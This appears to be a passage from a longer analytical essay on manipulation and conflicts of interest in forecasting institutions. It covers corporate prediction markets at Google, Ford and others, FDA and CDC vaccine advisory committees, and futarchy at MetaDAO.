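It is unclear how far this applies to markets with millions of dollars in them. In the experiment, prices recovered faster in busy markets, and a larger mistake offers a larger profit to whoever corrects it. But Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts that a push of a given size would last longer in a very valuable market, because reversing it would cost more and traders have limited money. Traders might also take a million-dollar bet as a sign that the bettor knows something. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, the 2026 study of wealthy traders, found in simulations that one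 rich, biased bettor could shift the price for a time, and for longer when the others followed the crowd or learned slowly. But the simulated bettors followed rules that the researchers had written, so the study can't show how real traders would respond.

Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that their results understate what a determined manipulator could do, because they traded only once in each market. A manipulator could buy again whenever the price slipped back, vary the size of the bets to avoid suspicion, and post comments to make the new price seem reasonable.

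## Prediction markets inside companies: Google, Ford and others

A company can also ask its own employees to bet on its projects. Suppose it has promised to launch a chat service by the end of the quarter. The engineers may know that the launch will be late long before their managers do, but may be reluctant to give them bad news. So the company hands out play money and opens a market with two contracts, which each pay one unit, one if the launch is on time and the other if it is late. If the "on time" contract trades at 0.40, which suggests about a 40% chance, a manager who had expected 80% can find out what is wrong, add engineers, postpone the advertising or cancel the project.

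An engineer on the chat team has mixed motives when she trades. She may win a prize for trading well, which gives her a reason to trade honestly. But a low price might lead the company to cancel her project or make her team look bad to senior managers, so she may want to keep it high. She may instead want it low, to get more staff or to make an on-time launch look impressive. She can also affect whether the launch is late.

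The prize is often the weakest of these motives. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) report in *Corporate Prediction Markets* that Google gave away $10,000 each quarter, or about $25 to $100 per active trader. Suppose the engineer's play money is worth $50 in expected prizes, and she thinks the launch has a 30% chance of being on time. If she spends it all on "on time" contracts at 50 cents, she expects to lose $20. Supporting the project therefore costs her only slightly more than it costs the marketing manager to give advice about her own budget. The engineer's colleagues have just as little to gain by correcting her.

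### Betting on a delay

Small prizes do at least reduce the temptation to interfere with the project. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models employees who can change the result they are betting on. Those who bet on success work harder to help the project, while those who bet on failure work to hold it back. Everyone in the model knows this, and the price reflects it.

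Suppose an optimist and a pessimist dislike risk equally. The optimist holds 100 contracts that each pay $1 if the launch is on time, and the pessimist holds 100 that each pay $1 if it is late. The table shows roughly how much effort, in dollars, each would put in to shift the odds of an on-time launch by a tenth in their own favour.

| Price of "on time" | Optimist's belief | Pessimist's belief | Worth of helping, to the optimist | Worth of sabotage, to the pessimist |
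|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 6% | $2 | $1 |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | $2 | $2 |
| 80% | 94% | 50% | $1 | $2 |

The values differ because the same shift in the odds matters most to someone who thinks success and failure are equally likely. Raising the odds by a tenth turns a 50% chance into 52.4%, but a 94% chance into only 94.5%. Sabotage therefore outweighs help when the market expects the project to succeed, and the reverse is true when it expects failure. At a price of 50%, the two cancel out and both employees have wasted their effort. Ottaviani and Sørensen also proved that, with two traders like these, the extra help can't lift a price above 50% if it would have been below 50% without that help.

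A team's overconfidence also makes it more profitable to sabotage the team's project. The pessimist in the bottom row can profit only because her colleague's confidence lets her buy "late" contracts for 20 cents when she thinks they are worth 50. If her colleague agreed that the chance was 50%, neither would want to bet against the other, and she would gain nothing from a delay.

The model assumes that helping and sabotaging take the same effort, but one engineer can probably delay a launch more easily than she can speed it up. The model also leaves out her salary and the risk of getting caught, which both discourage sabotage. With 100 contracts she would gain only $2, about what she earns in a few minutes.

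Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, add a cost or reward for effort. In their model, two employees decide each week whether to work hard or loaf, and also trade on their own project. If hard work is clearly costly or clearly rewarding, within certain limits, they choose as they would have without the market and forecast honestly. If they are indifferent between working hard and loafing, the market can lead them to loaf or to misreport. A market with small prizes is therefore less risky for a company that already rewards good work, though the proof relies on each employee assuming that the other doesn't plan ahead.

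In *Power Futarchy*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson proposes markets on a manager's career success with a direct safeguard. Everyone who could seriously harm that success starts with a stake in it and may not trade the stake below zero. In the chat example, the engineer would start with some "on time" contracts, which she could sell but not bet against, so she would never profit from a delay. But once she had sold them all, she could not push the price any lower, even if she knew the launch was hopeless.

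### Markets at three companies

In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied markets at Google, Ford and a third company, which they called Firm X. Their 2013 draft named it as Koch Industries, which refines oil and makes chemicals, paper and other materials. Cowgill had helped create Google's market before he became an economist.

| | Google | Ford | Firm X |
|---|---|---|---|
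| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Markets | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Main subjects | Company goals, outside news, fun | Weekly car sales, new car features | Economic data, prices, politics |
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in relevant departments | Employees chosen by hand |
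| Rewards | Cash raffle | A few $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |

Ford offers the best test of accuracy because it already paid experts to forecast its weekly sales. The market's average squared error was about 25% lower than theirs, so its typical error was about 14% smaller. The comparison covers only six vehicle models over 13 weeks, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The experts' forecasts still contained information that the market's lacked, since the combination of the two that best fitted actual sales gave the experts about a third of the weight.

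Google and Firm X had no official forecasts to compare with their markets. Google asked a product manager to divide the possible results, such as the number of Gmail users, into ranges that seemed equally likely, and employees then bet on the ranges. The market's squared error was 27% lower than that of a forecast based on the manager's ranges. At Firm X, the improvement over similar forecasts was 8% to 9%. These tests are less demanding than a comparison with official forecasts, because the managers may not have tried very hard and the traders could see the ranges before they bet.

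### Who was too optimistic

Google's traders overestimated the chances of results that were good for Google. The bias was strongest in markets on whether projects would finish on schedule. Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimated that an "on time" contract priced at 50 cents was worth about 25 cents. Markets on product quality and on demand for Google's products showed no clear bias, and traders were too pessimistic in markets on outside news.

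A company with a trigger at 50% would therefore have continued many projects that were likely to be late. Waiting for more trading would not necessarily have helped, because the bias was negligible in a market's first few trades but about 16 points between the 101st and 200th. However, fewer than a third of the markets had that many trades, and these may have been on subjects that encouraged wishful thinking.

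Contracts on good results were overpriced by about 21 points in the earliest markets, but Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that this optimistic bias had essentially disappeared by the end of their data. Traders who did poorly tended to drop out, while successful ones stayed and bet against the optimists.

At Ford, the problem was in the markets on new car features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner. A contract paid if enough people in a focus group wanted the feature at a given price. Contracts on features with only lukewarm support from employees traded at around 50%, but focus groups almost never wanted those features. The 2013 draft calls this an optimism bias, while the published abstract mentions optimism only at Google. Betting on a good result at Ford always meant buying, so the apparent optimism may have been a preference for buying over selling.

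Firm X's markets showed almost no bias. They covered topics such as unemployment and the price of spandex in China, which employees had little power to change and little reason to misrepresent. But its traders were hand-picked and made 220 trades each on average, compared with 48 at Google and 10 at Ford, so practice could also explain their accuracy.

### Honest optimism or deliberate distortion

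The bias in Google's markets was largest where employees had the most control over the result and the most to lose from a bad forecast. Team members and their friends, who made about 10% of the trades, tended to take the optimistic side, although the estimate for team members alone is too imprecise to be conclusive. This pattern could arise if teams were trying to make their projects look good, or if people sincerely overestimate how quickly they and their friends will finish something.

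Other evidence suggests the optimism was sincere. When Google's shares rose by 2%, prices for good results were 3 to 4 points higher the next day, and the effect then disappeared. An employee trying to protect her project would have no reason to exaggerate more after the shares rose. New employees were also more optimistic than experienced ones, as Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) had reported in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*. The new employees probably had less to protect, but they also had less experience of missed deadlines. Cowgill and Zitzewitz point out that the bias faded between 2005 and 2007, when there was no obvious change in employees' reasons to distort prices. They conclude that deliberate bias, overconfidence, mood and inexperience all probably played a part.

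Other traders partly corrected the optimism, whatever its cause. Programmers, who were likely to understand the projects, earned higher returns, and staff at headquarters tended to bet against the optimists. Their task was easier because anyone could guess which way a team would want its own price to move. Manipulators also failed in laboratory experiments when everyone knew they wanted a high price.

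There is even less evidence on outcome manipulation. Sabotage could in theory have produced the same pattern, by making projects finish on time less often than prices implied, but the prizes were far too small to make this likely. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to test whether having a market changed a goal's outcome by choosing at random which of Google's goals would have one, but they found that Google had too few suitable goals to detect an effect of plausible size.

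### Intel's alternative to trading

Intel tried a different method for forecasting sales, with features of the pari-mutuel betting used at many racetracks (Gillen, Plott and Shum, 2017, *A Pari-Mutuel-Like Mechanism for Information Aggregation*). In pari-mutuel betting, everyone who backs the winning horse shares the pool of money, so the proportion of money on each horse indicates how likely the crowd thinks it is to win. Applied to sales, this produces a probability for each possible range of sales instead of a single figure.

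An earlier version of the paper, *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation*, reports that the forecasts were very accurate at short horizons and beat Intel's official forecast 59% of the time. This modest advantage can't be compared directly with Ford's 25%, because it measures how often the new method won, not by how much. The results from the two companies suggest that employees can improve on official sales forecasts without a conventional trading market. But they provide little evidence about deadlines, because a single employee has much less influence over a quarter's sales than over a launch date.

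### How often a price decided anything

Few known decisions can be traced to these prices. In 2011 Ford announced that it had decided against a bicycle carrier and the in-car vacuum because of trading in its features market. Ford showed every feature in the markets studied to a focus group, whatever the price, so it never had to cancel bets, and its traders therefore lacked the solar trader's reason to lie. After two weeks, however, Ford began to pay them according to the market's final price, so traders who all believed a false price could profit from it just as they would from a true one.

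At Google, a senior executive told a company meeting that the market had given very low odds to hiring a new executive, a goal the company had missed for six quarters in a row. He joked that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". Management changed its plans for the job and filled it that quarter. As in the bank rescue, the forecast prompted the action that made it wrong, but in this case proving the forecast wrong was a success.

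Neither company is known to have let a market price trigger a decision automatically. A false price would therefore rarely have saved a project, so the accuracy figures are not evidence of how employees would behave if a price of 30% meant automatic cancellation.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers had internal markets closed or restricted after prices indicated trouble with a project. One of those projects later became a well-known failure. The managers may have wanted to avoid an early, public measure of their own performance, or they may have already known about the problem and not wanted to discourage staff. Companies can also have a legal reason to avoid such markets. If prices reveal that an important product is about to fail, the employees who see them have inside information about the company's shares, which is partly why Google avoided markets on its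 advertising revenue.

### Why companies gave up their markets

According to Information Transfer Economics (2015), Hanson responded to praise for the three companies' markets by pointing out that the companies had discontinued them. Google's first market closed in 2011 for reasons that had little to do with its forecasts. In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024), Dan Schwarz explains that the market's creators wanted to turn it into a public product but couldn't get permission from US regulators, and most of the team moved on.

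Schwarz started a second Google market, Gleangen, in 2020, and found that managers often had little use for better forecasts. He had already tried to introduce a market at Waymo, the self-driving car company, where a vice-president told him that it would spread safety information across the company, the opposite of what his division wanted. At Google, Schwarz offered to improve the forecasts behind purchases of computers and land for data centres. Most of the managers believed the market would be more accurate, but their forecasting process also helped decide which parts of the business would get scarce resources, and they didn't want to disrupt that.

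He concluded that companies would do better to ask about their competitors. When Google's employees bet on language models in 2022, most of the questions were about Google's own progress, but executives wanted to know what Microsoft and OpenAI would do. Questions about rivals also avoid most of the manipulation problem, since Google's employees can't delay a Microsoft product and don't lose their jobs if it succeeds.

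The forecasting group Samotsvety, in its review *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021), is more confident that companies fail to adopt these markets than about why. It suggests that the reasons may include poor software, disruption to working relationships and the difficulty of writing useful questions. *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* warns that forecasting enthusiasts have a self-serving reason to blame office politics, because it spares them from asking whether their forecasts are useful. Writing questions is certainly expensive. According to internal documents cited in NPR's *Meta plans to release AI-powered prediction market app, documents show* (2026), Meta closed an earlier public forecasting app because of this cost. Meta plans to have AI write the questions for its successor.

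### Employees who bet elsewhere

A few companies still run internal markets. About 15,000 Google employees had used Gleangen by late 2022, and in August 2024 a team at Google was still trying to make it useful to senior managers. The AI company Anthropic announced an internal market in 2024 with a "focus on decision-makers", but Schwarz doesn't report any decision that it has influenced. According to Jayaprakash in *Meta employees test prediction-market app, WSJ reports*, Meta's employees have been testing a points-based app called Takes as a possible product, not as a way to run the company.

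By 2026 employers had also begun to worry that staff would use inside information to bet on public prediction markets. Semafor contacted more than 100 firms and found that few had explicit rules on such bets (*Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets*, 2026). OpenAI had banned them and dismissed an employee who broke the rule. The Croatian technology site Bug reports in *Trgovanje povlaštenim informacijama* that a Google engineer is charged with using confidential information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket.

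That case concerns information, not sabotage, but it shows how much larger the stakes can be outside the company. With 100,000 contracts instead of 100, and enough money not to mind the risk, the pessimist who thinks an on-time launch is a toss-up would gain about $2,400 from shifting the odds by a tenth. Her employer can limit its own prizes but not her winnings on a public site. The investment firm Federated Hermes has responded by banning employees from holding prediction market accounts. Such a ban is hard to enforce on Polymarket, where an investigator can see which digital wallet placed a bet but not who owns it.

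## Drug and vaccine advisory committees

Many organisations get expert judgement by appointing a committee and counting its votes instead of running a market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a medicine, has about 30 committees of outside experts. At a public meeting, the company presents its evidence, members of the public may speak, and the experts often vote on a question such as whether the FDA should approve the medicine. The agency then makes the final decision.

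A vote like this combines predictions with value judgements. Two members may agree that a painkiller will cause one extra heart attack for every 1,000 patients and still vote differently, because only one of them thinks the pain relief is worth the risk. No later event can prove either of them wrong, so the FDA can't use a proper scoring rule to reward honest votes. It relies mainly on rules about who may vote.

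The FDA usually follows its advisory committees' votes, though it is not required to. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) describes a study of 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015, which found that the FDA went against the committee's advice in about one decision in five. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval et al., 2023) found that when the two disagreed, the FDA was more likely than its advisers to favour approval, and that it consulted committees less often over time. The rate of agreement probably overstates the committees' influence, since FDA staff study the same evidence and would often have reached the same conclusion without a vote.

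### Disclosure, recusal and waivers

Before each meeting, members must tell the FDA about any investments, grants, contracts or other interests linked to the topic, including those of their spouses and dependent children. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how the FDA handles conflicts of interest. Federal law generally bars a member from a meeting that could affect her financial interests. FDA staff can recuse her, excluding her from the meeting, or grant a waiver that lets her take part. They can grant a waiver only if they find that her interest is too small to affect her judgement, or that the need for her expertise outweighs the conflict. The FDA must publish the waiver, with the nature and size of the interest, at least 15 days before the meeting.

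Members may also have relationships that make them look partial, such as a close friendship with someone at the company. The FDA can authorise them to take part anyway, and did so 123 times across all its committees between the 2018 and 2024 fiscal years. It doesn't announce these authorisations, because government ethics regulations generally prohibit this.

Congress capped the number of conflict-of-interest waivers in 2007 and removed the cap in 2012. In 2019 the FDA withdrew its public explanation of how it identifies financial conflicts, and it had not published a replacement by March 2026. GAO examined 17 meetings, held between 2018 and 2025, of the committees that review opioid painkillers. The FDA's 496 invitations to members led to 15 recusals, seven authorisations and one waiver. The waiver went to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of shares in two competing firms.

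The rules are much looser for people who speak but don't vote. The FDA encourages public speakers to disclose who is paying them but doesn't require it. A company that can't get a friendly expert onto the committee can still pay for grateful patients to travel to the meeting and speak. A systematic review, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, found that the odds of favourable testimony were three to six times as high for public speakers with financial ties as for those without.

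### The vote on Vioxx, Bextra and Celebrex

In February 2005 a panel of 32 advisers considered three painkillers that raised the risk of heart disease. Merck had already withdrawn one, Vioxx, and the panel voted on whether it could return. Pfizer was still selling the other two, Bextra and Celebrex. The *New York Times* then found that ten of the advisers had recently worked for companies that made or were developing drugs of this type. CBS News' *Was Painkiller Panel Stacked?* gives the votes and the newspaper's recount without those ten.

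| Drug | Full panel, for and against the drug | Ten members with ties | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrex | 31–1 | 10–0 | 21–1 |
| Bextra | 17–13 | 9–1 | 8–12 |
| Vioxx | 17–15 | 9–1 | 8–14 |

(Two members abstained on Bextra.)

Without the ten members with ties, the panel would have rejected both Bextra and Vioxx. The ties could have changed the results without swaying all ten, because the panel would also have rejected both drugs if three of them had switched sides on Bextra and two on Vioxx.

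The panel heard nothing about these ties when it met. An official read a statement excusing members from conflict-of-interest concerns because the meeting dealt with "issues of broad applicability" and not with the approval of a product. But the votes mattered to particular companies. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that Merck's shares rose $3.76, or 13%, to $32.61 after the panel's decisions. FDA rules at the time could allow a member to vote while holding up to $100,000 of a company's shares, on which a 13% gain would be $13,000. However, the ties newspapers reported were mostly payments for research, consulting or speaking.

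In *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?*, Golec and Vernon (2009) argued that members usually have little to gain in this way. Their FDA-funded study of share prices around 24 committee meetings in 2006 found no significant overall effect from meetings on general topics, and mostly weak effects from meetings about particular products. But an average can hide the few meetings that matter most to investors, and the FDA had classified the 2005 painkiller meeting as general.

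Members of the panel offered specialty as another explanation for the split. California Healthline's *Grassley Requests Information on FDA’s COX-2 Inhibitor Panel’s Financial Ties to Industry* reports that the arthritis specialists voted 7–0 to keep Bextra on the market, while the drug-safety specialists voted 7–2 to remove it. Doctors who treat people in pain may value these drugs more than colleagues who study side effects do. Drug companies may also most want to hire the doctors who treat pain, so the recount can't separate the effect of money from the effect of specialty.

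The FDA did not follow the panel's advice on Bextra. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FDA panel turns down Merck pill* (2007), Pfizer withdrew the drug later in 2005 at the agency's request, and by 2007 Celebrex was the only one of the three still on sale.

### Ties to one company and ties to several

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, studied all 221 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. At least one voter declared a conflict of interest at 73% of them. The FDA recused members in only about 1% of cases.

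Only 76 of the meetings had a suitable vote on a particular drug, and 34 of those votes were unanimous. In the other 42, members with a tie to any affected company were 1.10 times as likely as their colleagues to vote for the drug. If half of the members without ties voted yes, 55% of those with ties would. If four of the 13 voters on a typical committee had ties, this difference would give the drug an average of 0.2 extra votes. This helps to explain why removing the members with ties would not have reversed the result of any of the 76 votes.

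The link came from members with ties to competitors of the drug's maker. They cast 36 votes for the drugs, compared with about 29 or 30 expected from their colleagues' votes at the same meetings. Members with ties to the drug's maker seemed less likely than others to support it, though this estimate came from 11 meetings and was very imprecise. The FDA objected that a tie to a competitor should give members a reason to vote against a drug, so these members were apparently voting against their own financial interests.

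Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, used a much larger sample of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. This made it possible to separate members with ties only to the drug's maker (the sponsor) from those who also had ties to its competitors. The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a favourable vote. An odds ratio of 1.49 turns even odds into odds of 1.49 to 1, or a 60% chance. The table puts both studies on the same scale.

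| Tie | Study | Published estimate | Yes votes, if members without ties split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Lurie and colleagues | Relative risk 0.74 (not significant) | 37% |
| Competitor | Lurie and colleagues | Relative risk 1.20 | 60% |
| Sponsor only | Pham-Kanter | Odds ratio 1.49 | 60% |
| Sponsor and competitors | Pham-Kanter | Odds ratio 1.16 (not significant) | 54% |
| Sponsor's advisory board only | Pham-Kanter | Odds ratio 4.97 | 83% |

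Pham-Kanter concluded that exclusive ties are associated with a bias towards the sponsor, while ties to several companies are not. This makes sense if a member who works for two rivals stands to lose whichever one the committee helps. But the evidence for a difference is weaker than it looks, because the published significance levels imply margins of error wide enough for the gap between 1.49 and 1.16 to be due to chance. They also imply that the true figure for advisory boards could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 15. The advisory board estimate was the most striking of several for different kinds of tie, so it may well be too high.

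Pham-Kanter's sample included the years that Lurie and colleagues studied, so their results are not fully independent. A third study, commissioned by the FDA in 2009, found no significant link between members' ties and their votes, according to The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* Lurie has since described the 2006 result as a "small" relationship in testimony published by the consumer group CSPI (2024).

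### Whether the money changes the vote

Even a strong link between advisers' ties to a drug company and their votes would not prove that the ties affected the votes, because a company has good reason to seek advisers who already like its drug.

Suppose that 50 of the 100 specialists in a field favour a new drug and 50 oppose it. The company hires ten of them for its advisory board, eight who favour the drug and two who oppose it. If serving on the board changes nobody's opinion and all 100 then vote, 80% of the board members will support the drug, compared with 47% of the others (42 of 90). The odds ratio is about 4.6, close to the one Pham-Kanter found for advisory boards, even though no vote has been distorted.

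Lurie and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their odd result. A tie to any drug company may be a sign that a member thinks well of the industry in general, which would make them more likely to vote for a drug whoever made it. They also suggest that the FDA had already screened out the members with the closest ties to sponsors.

Researchers could learn more by following the same committee members over time. If a member became more favourable to a company's drugs after it hired her, and less so after the work ended, selection would be a poor explanation. Even then, she might be sincere, because a consultant who spends months with a company's scientists hears the best arguments for its drug and may come to believe them.

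Excluding members with ties removes a bias if the money changes their votes, but creates one if companies merely hire people who already agree with them. In the second case, support for the drug in the example would fall from 50% to 47% because a few of its honest supporters could no longer vote.

### Losing the people who know most

Exclusion can also leave a committee without the knowledge it needs. The FDA once held a meeting on whether muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, could damage the heart and blood vessels. No cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest. Companies that develop heart drugs need cardiologists to run their trials, so the experts who know a treatment best have often worked for a company that sells it.

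Pink Sheet's *Conflict Over Conflicts* reports that recruiting members had always been difficult and became harder after the FDA tightened its rules. Lurie and colleagues were more optimistic, since seven of the 16 committees they studied kept the share of people with conflicts at or below 20%. But this may not work in every field. From June 2018 to September 2024, the FDA granted 24 waivers to members of its cancer-drug committee and none to members of nine other drug committees.

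The agency could let experts with ties speak and answer questions but not vote. The committee could still use their knowledge, but they could also still influence other members' votes. Nobody can say how many of the other 22 members in the 2005 recount changed their minds after listening to the ten. Pham-Kanter's results suggest a narrower rule that would exclude people who work only for the sponsor and keep those who also work for its rivals, but the difference between these groups is uncertain, which makes it a weak basis for policy.

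Patient and consumer representatives who vote may also have industry ties. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that some belong to groups that drug companies fund, and that the FDA has paid less attention to these representatives than to scientists.

### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises another US agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), on who should receive each vaccine and when. The CDC's director is supposed to consider this advice before making a recommendation, and insurance companies and some states use the process to decide which vaccines to cover. The committee's votes can therefore determine whether a family has to pay for a vaccine, even if the family's doctor ignores them.

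On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, ACIP. He said the committee suffered from "persistent conflicts of interest" and had become a rubber stamp for vaccines, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Conflicts of interest at CDC's ACIP were at 'historic low'*. He had also claimed that 97% of its members had conflicts. *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (Kanter et al., 2025) traced that number to a congressional report from 2000 about a single vaccine.

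The share of vaccine committee members who declared a conflict of interest at meetings fell from 42.8% in 2000 to 5.0% in 2024, according to BioSpace's *Conflicts of Interest in Vaccine Committees Have Been Plunging for Decades*. Medical Economics' *USC study* puts the share at 6.2% for 2016 to 2024 and reports that most of those conflicts involved research funding, not personal income.

The count covers only financial interests that members declared, so it would miss any they hid. A committee with no financial conflicts could still be the rubber stamp Kennedy complained about, if officials had appointed only vaccine enthusiasts. But a record of approvals is weak evidence of this, because a careful committee would also approve most vaccines if most of those it considered were good.

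Kennedy appointed new members, many of whom had expressed anti-vaccine views. In December 2025 the new committee weakened the recommendation for the hepatitis B vaccine. The following month the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommended for children, and Kennedy did not put that change to the committee.

Medical associations sued, and on 16 March 2026 federal judge Brian Murphy temporarily blocked these changes. He ruled that replacing the members had violated federal procedures, and wrote that only six of the committee's 15 members at the time appeared to have meaningful expertise in vaccines (Christensen, Howard and McPhillips, 2026, *US judge blocks Kennedy’s efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy*). He suspended 13 appointments and every vote the new committee had taken, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP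 Member Appointments* (2026), a statement by the groups that brought the case.

The committee cancelled its next meeting. Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell (2026) report in *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes* that even its members did not know whether it still existed. One member announced that the government would disband the committee and create a new one, then said a few hours later that officials had not decided. The government appealed the ruling in May, according to Techdirt's *Trump Admin Appeals ACIP Court Ruling* (2026).

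### Choosing the voters

Whoever appoints a committee can change its advice without asking anyone to lie. In a variation on the earlier example, the panel of twenty still has an average forecast of 18%, short of the 20% needed to trigger the action, but its members honestly disagree. Two forecast 9%, two forecast 11%, and so on up to two who forecast 27%.

An organiser who wants the action replaces both members at 9% and one of those at 11% with three experts who sincerely believe the chance is 25%. This raises the average to 20.3%, which triggers the action. Unlike a member who lies to raise the average, the new members expect no penalty because they are reporting what they believe, so paying more for accuracy would not prevent this kind of manipulation.

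The 2005 painkiller panel suggests how few changes in membership could reverse a vote. If officials had given four of the seven arthritis specialists' seats to drug-safety specialists who voted in the same proportions as the panel's other drug-safety specialists, the vote on Bextra would have gone from 17–13 in favour to about 16–14 against. There is no single correct mixture of the two specialties, so an organiser could defend either panel.

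Officials have many chances to make such choices. The FDA can appoint temporary members for a single meeting, after it knows which drug the committee will discuss. In the meetings that Lurie and colleagues studied, about a third of the people eligible to vote were consultants the agency had invited. The FDA usually asks for nominations before it appoints standing members, but its regulations also let the health secretary or the agency's commissioner appoint people directly. Conflict-of-interest rules apply to the people invited, so they leave officials with a great deal of power over who votes, though none of this shows that officials choose members for their likely votes.

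The health secretary may have reason to pack ACIP even though he can disregard its advice and the government argued in court that it was a "purely advisory entity". Insurers and states also look to the committee, and a recommendation that appears to come from independent experts may persuade people who would distrust the same decision from a politician.

The main legal safeguard is the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires committees to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", as quoted in Truthout's *Judge Blocks CDC Childhood Vaccine Changes Made by RFK Jr. Panel Picks* (2026). Courts can apply this requirement to an extreme case, but balance is hard to define when most experts agree. A committee split evenly between supporters and opponents of a vaccine would misrepresent a profession in which nearly everyone supports it.

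Drawing members by lot from a long list of qualified people would make it harder to pick them for their opinions. Staggered terms would stop one official from replacing everybody at once. But someone would still have to decide who counts as qualified, and a determined official could influence that decision. Going to court is slow. Nine months passed between the dismissals and Murphy's ruling, and the weaker hepatitis B recommendation was in place for the last three.

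## MetaDAO and Optimism: organisations that let markets choose

MetaDAO is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that holds money in common and carries out its decisions through software on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. It launched on the Solana blockchain in November 2023, according to Blockworks' *MetaDAO is making markets into its government*. Most DAOs let their token holders vote, but MetaDAO uses futarchy and has no committee that an official could pack. It measures welfare by the price of its own token, META, and anyone with money can trade on whether a proposal would raise that price.

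### How a proposal passes

In mid-2024 MetaDAO's leaders proposed selling a couple of million dollars' worth of META to pay for engineers, office space and other costs. Traders priced META at $435 if the proposal passed and $386 if it failed (CoinDesk, *Crypto VC Paradigm Invests in MetaDAO as Prediction Markets Boom*, 2024), and the sale went ahead.

Each price came from a conditional market. The software handles refunds by issuing a "pass" dollar and a "fail" dollar for every dollar deposited. Suppose a trader deposits $4,350 and receives 4,350 of each. She thinks META will be worth $450 if the proposal passes, so she spends her pass dollars on ten pass tokens at $435 each. If the proposal passes, the tokens turn into ten ordinary META and her fail dollars become worthless. If it fails, the pass tokens become worthless and her fail dollars turn back into $4,350. She can also spend the fail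 dollars in the other market, so one deposit backs bets in both.

Trading lasts three days by default, according to Reflexivity Research's *MetaDAO Overview*. The software then compares each market's average price over time, and the proposal passes if the pass market's average is higher by a set margin. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* gives the margin as 3%, so if the fail price averages $386, the pass price has to average about $397.60.

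Averaging makes last-minute manipulation very expensive. If the pass price had stood at $386 for 71 hours, a manipulator acting only in the final hour would have to push it to about $1,220 to raise the 72-hour average enough. MetaDAO also limits how fast the price used in the average can move. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* found that a 60-second average was enough to end manipulation on Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract.

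The drawback is that late news hardly counts. Suppose that in the last hour traders learned something that cut META's value under the proposal from $435 to $350. The average would fall by about $1.20, and a harmful proposal would pass. Hanson's advice to measure prices over a short period just before the decision would catch the news, but it would also make a push cheaper. (Hanson is not a neutral judge of MetaDAO. CoinDesk (2025) reported that its founder, a programmer who goes by Proph3t, had discussed the design with him for at least a year and had formally proposed hiring him.)

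### A quarter of a million dollars in the pass market

In February 2024 Ben Hawkins, who worked for the Solana Foundation but was acting on his own, asked MetaDAO to sell him $50,000 worth of META at $33 a token. The market price was $50 to $60, so he stood to gain roughly $26,000 to $41,000 at MetaDAO's expense. According to CoinDesk's *L'obiettivo è aumentare i numeri* (2024), he committed just over $250,000 to raising the pass price.

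Other traders sold META to Hawkins. In *Revolutionizing Governance*, an episode of the podcast Behind The Screen with Gramajo, Proph3t explained that if the proposal passed, they would have Hawkins's money and could buy back more META than they had sold. Some bought META on the ordinary market to sell to him. They began running short of money, and one looked for a richer trader to bid up the fail price. The proposal failed.

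Hawkins lost very little by failing, because the software returned whatever he had spent in the pass market. Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO* quotes Proph3t as saying that Hawkins bid about twice the going price. If he had succeeded after spending the full $250,000 at $110 on tokens worth $55, he would have lost $125,000 to gain at most $41,000. He told CoinDesk that his broader aim was to draw attention to MetaDAO. The episode shows that traders will sell to someone who openly overpays, but it is little evidence of what happens when a manipulator has more to win than to lose.

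Another event made the result harder to interpret. A day before trading ended, the investment firm Pantera Capital offered to buy $50,000 of META at no more than $100 a token, and within a day the market price rose from $85 to over $1,000. If Hawkins's proposal had then passed, the traders who had sold to him at twice the old price would have lost heavily, even though they were right about his proposal.

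Blockworks reports that traders also rejected a deal with Pantera, which had offered $50,000 for META tokens worth at least $500,000 at $1,000 each. Proph3t had wanted to reward the firm because he thought its involvement could raise MetaDAO's chance of success from 5% to 15%. Pantera had also promised to advise other companies on futarchy. Proph3t may have been right. The market forecast META's price with and without the deal, but because traders rejected it, only the price without it could be observed.

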